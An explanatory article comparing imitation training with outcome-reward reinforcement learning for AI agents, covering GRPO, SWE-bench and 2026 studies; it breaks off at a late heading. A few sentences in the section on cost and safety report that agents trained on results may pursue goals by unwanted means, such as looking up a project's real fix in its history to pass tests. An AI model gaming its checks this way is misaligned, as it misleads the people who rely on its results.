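# Training AI Agents by Imitating Recorded Trajectories Instead of Rewarding Outcomes

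## How agents are trained by imitation and by outcome reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to search a file. Software outside the model, called the environment, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next action. Agents repair software, operate desktop applications and administer servers, and one task can take a hundred or more exchanges.

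Developers train agents in two main ways. In imitation, which the literature calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or behavior cloning, they collect recordings of a person or another model doing tasks and train the model to predict what the recorded agent did at each point. In reinforcement learning (RL) from outcome reward, they let the model try the tasks itself, score only the end result of each attempt, and make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Many agents are trained both ways, usually with imitation first. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill at long tasks depends on the reward, and whether imitation alone could produce that skill.

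### A recorded attempt

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, printed complete recordings of an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, repairing bugs in open-source Python projects. One bug was in requests, a library for sending web requests. A user had reported that under Python 3 the library turned the byte string b'GET' into the literal text "b'GET'", stray characters included, so that servers answered "404 Not Found". The attempt condenses to six steps:

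1. The agent searched for the file that the report named, `sessions.py`. The environment listed two copies, and the agent picked the one outside the build folder.
2. It opened the file, saw the first 100 of 671 lines, and searched for the function at fault. The environment pointed to line 428.
3. It replaced line 428 with a few lines that first decode a byte string into ordinary text.
4. It wrote a short script that sends a request with a byte-string method, and ran it. The script printed status code 200, which means success.
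5. It deleted the script.
6. It submitted the change.

Before each command, the model also wrote a few sentences of reasoning. The full record of instructions, reasoning, commands and replies is called a trajectory, or recording. A rollout is one attempt by a model at a task. The final change to the code is called a patch, and in this case it passed the tests. The library's developers had instead fixed the bug by calling a conversion function already in the library, and Yang and colleagues noted that the agent's patch might be harder to maintain.

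### What imitation optimizes

SFT adjusts the student, the model in training, so as to minimize a loss. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) writes that loss out for models that use tools; for a single recording it comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k} m_k \log p_k$$

The index k runs over the recording's tokens (word fragments), and training averages the loss over all recordings. The term p_k is the probability the student gives token k after reading everything before it. The mask m_k is 1 for tokens the recorded agent wrote and 0 for tokens the environment returned. In the requests example, the loss includes the search command and the edit to line 428, but not the hundred lines of file that the environment printed between them. The student still reads those lines, because each p_k depends on all earlier tokens. Without the mask, much of the training would go into predicting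 file listings and error messages.

A recorded token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student already gives it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the student gives it 1%. Training therefore changes the student most where it was unlikely to produce the recorded token.

The formula has no term for whether the patch worked. Suppose the recording contains the developers' own fix for line 428. A student that favors the decoding check gets a high loss there, even though both repairs pass the tests. The formula also treats recorded mistakes as targets. In another of Yang and colleagues' recordings, on a bug in the code checker pylint, the agent ran a search command that failed, ran the identical command again, then changed it and went on to fix the bug. A student that imitates this recording learns to repeat the failed command along with the fix.

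### What outcome reward optimizes

Outcome-rewarded RL starts from the student's own attempts. A checker gives each attempt τ a reward r(τ), typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training maximizes the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(\tau)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the student that makes the attempts, and θ denotes its current parameters. If the reward is 0 or 1, the objective is the share of attempts that succeed. It uses no recordings of anyone else, and any route to a passing result scores the same.

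The difficulty is that one number has to guide changes to a very large number of tokens. A software-repair trajectory often runs to 32,000 tokens or more. The usual method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which many agent developers have since adopted. GRPO has the model make a group of G attempts at the same task and gives each attempt an "advantage", its reward relative to the rest of the group:

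$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts at the requests bug pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update then makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failing attempts less likely.

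A success counts for more when fewer attempts in the group succeed. A passing attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only about +0.38 if seven pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A model must therefore succeed at least occasionally before GRPO can improve it. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with eight attempts per task on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, where a group is more likely to contain both passes and failures.

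The full objective adds two brakes. For each token in an attempt with advantage A, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ [\rho]_{1-\varepsilon}^{1+\varepsilon}\,A\big) - \beta K$$

averaged over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group. Here ρ is the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the model made the attempt. The bracketed term is ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes any gain from pushing the ratio further than ε in the favored direction. K measures how far the student has drifted from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL, and β sets how heavily that drift counts.

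Developers adjust this recipe freely. In *SWE-Master*, an openly documented training pipeline for software agents, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) dropped the drift penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and compared each attempt with the average of the others. In the example above, a pass would then get +0.86 and a failure −0.29. They also had to adjust the reward. Early in training, about 20% of attempts scored zero because they ran out of time, tokens or turns before submitting anything, though about 24% of those had repaired the bug. Song and colleagues began submitting the unfinished work automatically and giving it half credit if it passed.

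GRPO would not single out the pointless repeat in the pylint recording either, since the repeated command would receive the same positive advantage as the decisive edit if that attempt were part of a group. GRPO corrects this only by comparing many attempts. If attempts with such repeats fail more often, the negative advantages should eventually outweigh the positive ones. SFT on a fixed set of recordings has no such correction, but it provides a target at every token.

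### Three choices that separate the methods

Li and colleagues put these methods into one common form. Each of them repeatedly maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\ a \sim p_a}\left[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where a situation s is everything the agent has seen up to some turn, a is an action in that situation, and w is a weight. Leaving aside extras such as the drift penalty, the methods differ in whose situations the student trains on, whose actions serve as targets, and how much each action counts.

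| Method | Situations | Target actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The teacher's | The teacher's | 1 for every action |
| Outcome-rewarded RL | The student's | The student's | The advantage |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's | Log of the teacher's probability for the action over the student's |
| Li and colleagues' DAgger-style method | A mixture of both | The teacher's | 1 for every action |

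The teacher is the model or person whose behavior the student copies. On-policy distillation still trains on the student's own attempts, but replaces the test result with a weight for each token that compares the teacher's probability with the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 10%, the weight is log(0.1/0.6), about −1.8, and training makes the token less likely. In the DAgger-style method, named after an older imitation algorithm, the teacher and student take turns acting, and the teacher supplies the target at every turn. Both methods aim to reduce covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the student's own actions lead to.

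Switching from SFT to RL changes all three choices at once. When RL does better in an experiment, the cause may be the reward, but it may also be that the student practiced in its own situations, or that its targets were close to what it would have written anyway. *DeepSeekMath* made a similar comparison two years earlier and included a useful intermediate case, fine-tuning a model on its own attempts after discarding the wrong ones. In that case the situations and actions are the student's, as in RL, but each weight is either 1 or 0. Of the eight attempts at the requests bug, two would get a weight of 1 and six a weight of 0, so training would not push the model away from the failures.

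### Where outcome reward can enter

"Imitation" describes only how the student is trained. Outcome reward may already have shaped the recordings the student learns from, and it can do so in two ways.

Training a student on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. The teacher's developers may have trained it with RL, in which case the student copies behavior that outcome reward produced. For example, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with GRPO on mathematics problems, collected correct solutions from the trained model, and used ordinary SFT to train the original base model on them.

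Outcome reward can also enter through the selection of recordings. In rejection sampling, developers generate many attempts and keep those that pass a check. For their SFT comparison, Li and colleagues had a teacher model attempt 2,338 software tasks and kept the 684 trajectories whose patches passed the tests. Every action the student sees still has a weight of 1, but the selection in effect gives actions from failed attempts a weight of 0. Song and colleagues collected between 3 and 12 attempts at each issue and discarded the failures. They also dropped issues that the teachers always or never solved, so test results determined the mix of tasks as well.

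Outcome reward can also enter at a third point, when the student itself is updated, as in GRPO. This includes updates made before the imitation experiment began. Many experiments start from a released "instruct" model, which its developer has already trained further after teaching it to predict raw text, possibly with RL. Hou and colleagues avoided this by starting from base models.

A single pipeline can combine several of these. Song and colleagues recorded two teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, filtered the recordings by tests, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on them, and then trained it with GRPO, a form of RL. The student solved 57.8% of the problems on a standard software benchmark after SFT and 61.4% after RL. The 57.8% reflects reward as well as imitation, since tests had selected the recordings and the teachers' behavior depended on whatever RL their developers had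 used.

Reward-free imitation uses no outcome reward to train the demonstrator, select the recordings or train the student. None of the runs described so far clearly meets this definition. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, came closer on selection. Their teacher model changed a codebase, then tried to reproduce the change from a written description. The researchers selected recordings by how many lines of the first patch reappeared in the second, without running tests. But the demonstrator was a model, so whether SERA meets the definition also depends on how that model was trained.

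People also learn from results, but the definition covers only rewards that developers apply to models, so a human demonstrator counts as reward-free. However, developers may add a model's output to recordings of people. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) describes recordings of people operating a computer, which capture clicks and keystrokes but no reasoning. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a plausible thought for each human action and then propose alternative actions. If outcome reward helped to train Claude, some of its effect may have entered the data through those additions.

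### Why anyone wants a substitute

The more immediate reason is cost. RL on software tasks needs isolated environments that run throughout training, and a system to coordinate thousands of attempts with updates to the model. Shen and four colleagues trained their agent by SFT alone for about $2,000, and estimated that matching the performance of SkyRL, an RL-trained system, cost 26 times less with their method. The estimate rests on fitted scaling curves, and the $2,000 covers generating the data and training the student, but not building the teacher. They also concede that RL may be the only way forward at the frontier, where there is no stronger teacher to copy. The other reason is safety, since rewarding results over long tasks may teach a model to pursue its goals by means nobody wanted. Song and colleagues, for example, blocked two commands that display a project's history, because an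 agent could use them to look up the real fix and still pass the tests. Copying an RL-trained teacher saves just as much money, but the safety benefit depends on whether the student learns the teacher's bad habits along with its skills.

### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence on agents:

- SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects an agent can resolve, with the projects' own tests as the judge.
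- Terminal-Bench measures how many realistic command-line tasks an agent can complete; version 2.0, which Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, describe, has 89, each with its own environment and tests.
- OSWorld measures how many everyday computer tasks an agent can carry out across real applications; the original set in *OSWorld* (2024) has 369, with scripts that check the result.

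All three benchmarks score end results, which is also what outcome-rewarded RL trains on. An agent trained by RL on software tests has been trained for almost exactly the score that SWE-bench Verified reports. This may give it an advantage over an imitation-trained agent on the benchmark that it would not have in ordinary use.

Benchmark scores also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions have entered training data, and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead. By OpenAI's count, frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparing two training methods applied to the same starting model, which is how most of the research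 on imitation uses it. OSWorld's makers corrected its original tasks in July 2025 and released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the new version is a separate benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

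## The case that imitation is enough

Agents trained only by SFT have often been weak. Supporters of imitation blame the recordings, saying they were too few, covered too narrow a range of tasks, or taught students the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. They argue that a student can become a capable agent without RL if developers collect enough good recordings and train on them carefully. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this case for software repair in *SWE-Lego*. They object that RL requires more computing and heavier infrastructure, and that RL training can collapse if the settings are slightly wrong. Their claim does not address how the teachers acquired their skill.

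### Learning from imperfect recordings

Tao and colleagues built 32,119 repair tasks from more than 3,000 Python projects. Developers' merged code changes supplied 18,409 of them, and the rest were bugs that the researchers inserted into working code. The inserted bugs are easier, with fixes averaging 19 changed lines against 138 for the real ones, and they supplied about two thirds of the successful recordings. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, had up to 100 turns per task. The researchers hid the parts of each project's history that could reveal the fix, and kept about 14,100 recordings whose repairs passed the tests. They then added 4,000 in which the teacher found the right file but failed to repair it, which raised the smaller student's score from 41.0% to 42.2%.

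To keep the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, Tao and colleagues searched the environment's replies for error messages and set the mask to 0 for the action that caused each one. The student still reads the failed command and the error, and still learns the correction that comes next. The researchers did not mask actions whose errors came from running tests or reproducing a bug, since making the program fail is part of those tasks.

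They also ordered the recordings by length, starting with those of up to 50 turns and adding longer ones in two further stages. They used length as a simple measure of difficulty because the teacher's success rate fell steeply as recordings grew longer. The table gives the resulting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 23.2% |
| Plain SFT | 39.4% | 48.8% |
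| SFT with ordering by length | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| SFT with error masking | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| SFT with both | 42.2% | 52.6% |

Most of the gain came from the recordings themselves. At 32B, plain SFT added 25.6 points, and the two refinements added another 3.8. The more basic mask, which keeps the environment's output out of the loss, can have a larger effect than these refinements. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) tested it in midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and SFT. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 37.8% after SFT when midtraining used the mask and 27.5% without it.

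Tao and colleagues also tracked why the 8B student failed as it made four passes over the data. At first, 39% of its failures came from not reproducing the bug. That problem vanished after the first pass, and running out of turns became the main one. By the end, most failures came from editing the wrong place or writing a wrong fix. SFT seems to have taught the routine of a repair quickly and judgment about the fix more slowly.

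### Choosing the tasks

SWE-Lego covers one kind of work. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in the OpenThoughts-Agent project, described in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They ran more than 100 experiments, changing one stage of data preparation at a time. In a typical experiment, they collected 10,000 recordings, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them and ran the resulting model three times on each of three benchmarks: 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench 2.0; and OT-TBLite, a set of 100 similar terminal tasks meant for quick testing.

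The source of the tasks made the largest difference. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources, and the resulting students scored between zero and 32.3% on the SWE-bench sample. The top source was SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic bugs, but its advantage was mostly on software repair. A student trained on questions from SuperUser, a help forum for computer users, scored only 13.3% on the SWE-bench sample but 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, where the SWE-smith student scored 6.4%. A mixture of the four best sources kept most of SWE-smith's advantage on the SWE-bench sample and most of SuperUser's on Terminal-Bench.

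Selecting sources from 95 candidates by benchmark score favors those that resemble the benchmarks, and some that scored well by chance. Raoof and colleagues guarded against this by holding back five other benchmarks until they had finalized the recipe.

Selecting the individual tasks that drew the longest answers from GPT-5, a rough sign of difficulty, also raised the average score by about 3 points over a random choice. Having a language model rewrite tasks to make them harder or clearer gave no reliable gain at this scale. For *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 102,582 pairs of code versions from before and after a merged change, and kept 2,308 in which the change made failing tests pass without breaking others. They credit their student models' gains to this checking rather than to a stronger teacher.

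More recordings helped only if the tasks varied. Raoof and colleagues found that recording more attempts at the same tasks barely improved scores between 31,600 and 100,000 recordings. One of their four sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 distinct questions. When they had a model reword these into more than 21,000 versions, scores kept rising up to 100,000 recordings. The underlying problems were still the same, so varied wording alone helped at this size.

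### Choosing the teacher

The best agent isn't necessarily the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues recorded several models on the same mix of tasks and trained a separate 8B student on each model's recordings. The table compares four of these students with their teachers' results on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where all four teachers ran with the same minimal tools.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Teacher's tokens per task | Student: SWE-bench sample | Student: OT-TBLite | Student: Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
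|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0% | 0.85 million | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 1.48 million | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 1.17 million | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 1.50 million | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% |

Raoof and colleagues ranked GLM-4.7 first as a teacher and used it for the final dataset, but its lead was small. The students of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 had slightly higher plain averages and were better at software repair. The bottom of the ranking is clear, since the strongest agent produced the weakest student on every benchmark.

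They do not explain this, but one possible reason is that the SFT loss trains the student to copy every step of an attempt, while a benchmark score depends only on how the attempt ends. A very capable model can go almost straight to the fix, leaving out searches and checks that an 8B student would need. GPT-5.3-Codex used only a little over half as many tokens per task as GLM-4.7 on the leaderboard, although that was with different software and different tasks. A developer may also withhold a model's reasoning, so the recordings contain its commands but not the thinking that led to them. No one has tested either explanation on these students.

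Another of the project's experiments is consistent with the first. Of the three filters tried, dropping recordings with fewer than five turns produced the best student. Longer recordings also contain more text to learn from, so Raoof and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 145 million tokens in each dataset. The student trained on longer recordings averaged 18.0%, against 14.5% for the one trained on a random selection. The final dataset uses this filter, and no step in building it checks whether the teacher succeeded.

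Passing the tests is a poor guide to how useful a recording is for training. In *SWE-Prime* (2026), students trained on a carefully chosen tenth of the successful recordings beat students trained on all of them, by as much as a relative 24.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Many earlier SFT results therefore probably understate how well imitation can work.

### Against agents trained by reward

Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recordings to produce OpenThinkerAgent-32B, which averages 44.8% over seven benchmarks. These are SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and five held-out benchmarks covering code editing, function calling, medical records, general research questions and financial analysis. Two agents that other groups trained by RL from the same base model average about 27%. This gap appears to favor imitation strongly. The same table also includes two agents trained by SFT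 only on software tasks.

| Model | Training | Training data | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | SFT, mixed tasks | 100,000 recordings | 54.0% | 26.2% | 44.8% |
| SWE-Lego-32B | SFT, software | 18,000 recordings | 51.0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| SERA-32B | SFT, software | 25,000 recordings | 49.4% | 9.7% | 28.1% |
| SA-SWE-32B | RL, software | 4,500 tasks | 39.4% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
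| DeepSWE-Preview | RL, software | 4,500 tasks | 42.2% | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | None of these | None | 29.1% | 7.5% | 22.8% |

SERA learned by imitation, but its average is barely higher than that of the RL agents, so much of OpenThinkerAgent's lead comes from the range of tasks it trained on. An agent trained only on fixing bugs is unlikely to improve much at querying medical records, whichever training method is used.

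On software repair itself, the SFT agents still lead by 7 to 15 points, but even there the comparison does not isolate the training method. The RL agents trained on far fewer tasks, although the counts are not directly comparable because RL makes several attempts at each task. More importantly, the RL agents had no stronger model to copy. OpenThinkerAgent learned from GLM-4.7, which solves 63.9% of SWE-bench Verified in Raoof and colleagues' own tests and averages 55.7% over the seven benchmarks. The table supports the practical claim that a developer with access to a much stronger model does better to copy it broadly than to run RL on a few thousand software tasks. It is not evidence that reward would add nothing to a well-trained imitator.

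### Adding reward to a trained imitator

Raoof and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recordings of GLM-4.7 working on SWE-smith tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 short programming problems, giving a reward only if the tests passed.

| 8B model | SWE-bench sample | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
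| RL only | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| SFT only | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

RL did little for a model that could hardly act as an agent, as expected, because RL learns only from successes and such a model rarely succeeds. When applied after SFT, RL raised the average of the three scores from 15.1% to 21.7%. Repeat runs with slightly different settings scored between 19.7% and 21.7%, so the gain was not limited to one run. On the SWE-bench sample, the model solved 18 tasks it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the strict version of the imitation view, because it comes from a group that had put great effort into its recordings.

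Supporters reply that developers can collect more recordings instead. The same base model trained by SFT alone on 100,000 recordings averages 27.4% over the seven benchmarks, and the SFT-then-RL model averages 27.9%, a difference well within the noise. The SFT-only model is better on the full SWE-bench Verified (38.9% against 31.9%) and worse on Terminal-Bench. At this size, RL on 5,000 problems raised the average about as much as another 90,000 recordings did.

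The RL run may not have used more compute than SFT on 100,000 recordings. Raoof and colleagues report that training an 8B model on 10,000 recordings took 160 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 recordings would take about 1,600, not counting the teacher's time. The RL run took 46 hours on 24 older GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. SFT uses little compute on a small dataset, but much of that saving disappears when it needs ten times the data to match RL.

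The criticism that RL is unstable holds up better. During the RL run, the average reward rose to about 0.51 and then fell to about 0.14, as the model spent so long thinking that about 80% of attempts timed out. The researchers used a version saved before the collapse. A second run on a different set of tasks improved steadily, so RL does not always collapse.

The two methods also worked best with different data. The programming problems that worked best for RL had ranked 85th of 95 as a source of recordings. SWE-smith, the best source for SFT, left the average score unchanged when used for RL, perhaps because the model had already learned from recordings of those tasks. An experiment that gave both methods the same tasks could therefore heavily favor one of them, even though it would look fair.

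It is uncertain whether RL would add as much to a larger model trained by imitation. Raoof and colleagues did not try RL at 32B parameters. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, using a 30-billion-parameter model, struggled to get clear gains from RL after strong SFT, but they report only one short run. Perhaps the model had already learned from SFT most of what RL would have taught it. But they also observed that very long SFT can make a model less able to improve through RL, so the small gain may instead be a side effect of the imitation.

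### How far behind the frontier

Open SFT-only agents have improved quickly during 2026. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of around 30 billion parameters on 207,489 recordings, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 61.7%. The highest SFT-only score, 74.3%, comes from a 120-billion-parameter model by Singhal and colleagues. Before SFT, they midtrained it on 280 billion tokens, mostly code and its history with a small share of agent recordings.

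On September 1, 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and ten models at 92% or more, and stopped running the benchmark on new models because it no longer separated them. The best open SFT-only agent trails Opus 5 by about 23 points, and those near 30 billion parameters trail it by about 35. Size alone does not explain the gap, since Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model than most of these agents, scored 86.0%.

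These figures come from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the difference probably favors the SFT agents. Before midtraining and after a shorter round of SFT, Singhal and colleagues' large model scored 71.3% in their usual test harness but between 48.4% and 59.8% in five others. A small amount of midtraining raised that range to between 58.0% and 67.8%, still below its score in the usual harness. The 74.3% model might therefore have scored lower in Vals AI's minimal harness.

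The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Ahmad and colleagues' agent solves 36.8% of them. Singhal and colleagues' large model solves 53.9% without midtraining and 51.8% with it, a difference they don't consider meaningful. By June 2026 the frontier had reached 80.3%, about 26 points above the higher of those two scores. Wombatech's *swe bench pro*, a comparison of published scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's own harness. The best score that month on the benchmark maker's standardized leaderboard was 59.1%, from the older GPT-5.4, so part of the 26-point gap may again reflect the harness.

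SFT-only agents look weakest on long tasks. Singhal and colleagues also tested their large model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks written from scratch (and unrelated to the RL agent DeepSWE-Preview). The model solves 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified but only 15.7% of DeepSWE, or 11.7% without midtraining. Any agent should do worse on harder tasks, so imitation cannot account for the whole drop. But the results show that an agent can score well on ordinary bug fixing and still do poorly on long projects.

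Agents trained by imitation may trail the frontier partly because their teachers do. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 32-billion-parameter student that scores 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 69.6% for its teacher. OpenThinkerAgent closed about two thirds of the gap between its base model and its teacher, GLM-4.7. Newer models score far higher than either teacher. GLM 5.3, for instance, scores 95.4% on Vals AI's list. If students keep getting this close to their teachers, stronger teachers should produce much better students. However, GPT-5.3-Codex did poorly as a teacher, which is a reason to doubt that the improvement will be automatic, and neither student has yet overtaken the model it copied.

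## The case that outcome reward teaches what imitation cannot

Ludwig and colleagues' student and OpenThinkerAgent both score below the models they copied, as supporters of outcome reward would expect. A fixed set of recordings contains only the solutions the teacher found, so a student that copies them has little chance of finding a better one. A model that makes its own attempts can find a solution its teacher never used, and the test result shows that the solution works.

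The argument also applies to bad habits. Suppose a student tends to submit its patch as soon as one test passes, and its teacher never does. SFT makes the habit rarer in situations like those in the recordings, because raising the probability of the recorded action lowers the probability of the others. But no recording shows the habit leading to failure, and the student may still submit early in situations the teacher never reached. Under RL, the student submits early, some of those attempts fail, and the update makes the habit less likely in the situations where it appeared.

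However, RL can only reinforce a new solution if the agent sometimes finds it by chance. Before starting RL in *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran their SFT-trained software agent eight times on each candidate task and kept about 2,000 tasks that it solved at least once but no more than half the time. If RL mainly makes rare successes common, it may make an agent more reliable without making it more capable.

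### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

An ordinary score cannot separate these possibilities. A rise from 30% to 60% could mean that the agent solves problems it never solved before, or that it more often solves the ones it used to solve now and then. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, proposed a measure called PASS@(k,T) to tell them apart. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may consult the environment at most T times. If an agent makes n attempts at a question and c of them succeed, the estimate is

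$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

One success in 64 attempts gives 1.6% for k = 1, 25% for k = 16 and 100% for k = 64. The measure is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, while at k = 64 a question counts in full if the agent solved it even once. The limit T is there because some questions require several searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to identify the director before it can search for that person.

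Zhai and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model, one trained further by SFT, and one trained further by RL, using GRPO. They trained both on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a public question-answering dataset. Half the questions compare two things that the agent can look up separately, and half need searches that build on earlier results. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and a search tool that returned the paragraph closest to the agent's query. The RL model received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

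The test used 100 new questions of each kind, plus 100 mathematics problems without the search tool. Every model attempted every question 64 times, with up to five searches per attempt when the search tool was available. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

| Test questions | Released model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
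| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| All 300 | 243 | 247 | 251 |

On the chained questions, the RL model solved five that the released model never solved, and lost one. The SFT model gained three and lost seven. The RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model never did, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model never did. Zhai and colleagues conclude that rewarding outcomes taught the model new capabilities, while imitation took some away.

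The RL model's advantage over the released model appears only with repeated attempts, as its success rates on the chained questions show:

| Attempts allowed | Released model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

Here the released model is slightly ahead of the RL-trained model at one attempt, but falls behind as the number of attempts grows. If RL had only made the model more reliable, its lead should have been largest at one attempt and then shrunk, as earlier research on mathematics had found.

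These differences rest on small counts, however. The RL model and the released model differ on only six chained questions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The nine-to-one split between RL and SFT would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but that figure ignores variation between training runs. An RL checkpoint saved 150 steps earlier in the 1,000-step run solved 78 chained questions, only one more than the released model. Scores also moved on mathematics, which neither method trained on. The SFT model solved five more mathematics problems than before, a larger change than the four-question lead behind the claim about new capabilities.

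Failing 64 attempts also does not prove that a model cannot solve a question. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 64 about half the time. And most of the chained questions did not need a chain, since the released model solved 67 of the 100 when it could search only once.

A user who takes the agent's first answer might even prefer the SFT model. It did worst on chained questions but answered 39.8% of comparison questions correctly on a single attempt, against 27.8% for the RL model and 18.6% for the released model. The SFT model averaged about 34% over both kinds of question, the RL model 31% and the released model 27%.

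The weakest part of the comparison is the demonstrations the SFT model copied. Zhai and colleagues built one per question from a template, using HotPotQA's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer, rather than recording an agent at work. Each demonstration searches for the exact title of a correct paragraph, gets it, does the same for the other paragraph and then answers. No search fails, so the demonstrations never show how to recover from a bad result. Both models trained on the same questions, but the RL model practiced on about 16,000 attempts of its own, while the SFT model had only 200 demonstrations.

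These demonstrations probably explain much of what SFT lost. Over 64 attempts at a chained question, the SFT model tried only 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with about 40 for the released model and about 46 for the RL model. It had learned one way of searching, so it gained less from repeated attempts. Training on several different recordings per question, including some with failed searches, might have preserved more variety, but the study did not test this.

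Zhai and colleagues' account of how RL helped is also more modest than their conclusion. They examined the five chained questions that the RL model solved and the released model did not. The released model usually found the right first paragraph, but then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The RL model's first search was nearly the same, but it then copied the linking name from the paragraph and searched for that. They describe the change as a reweighting, in which RL shifts probability toward strategies the model already had. On that account, RL made a rare success common enough to show up in 64 attempts. That is useful, and it may be all that "new capability" means in practice, but it is a weaker claim than saying RL invented a strategy.

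The later paper *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same kind of measure and also reports that RL can extend what a model can solve, though the advantage may shrink or reverse when the agent has few turns. It attributes the gains mainly to completing long tasks and recovering from errors, not to consistently better individual actions. If so, the benefit of RL should be easier to see on long software tasks than on short question-answering tasks.

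### What RL adds after imitation

Running RL after SFT usually improves an agent further, though by less than SFT did. This suggests that imitation had not already taught the agent everything that reward can teach.

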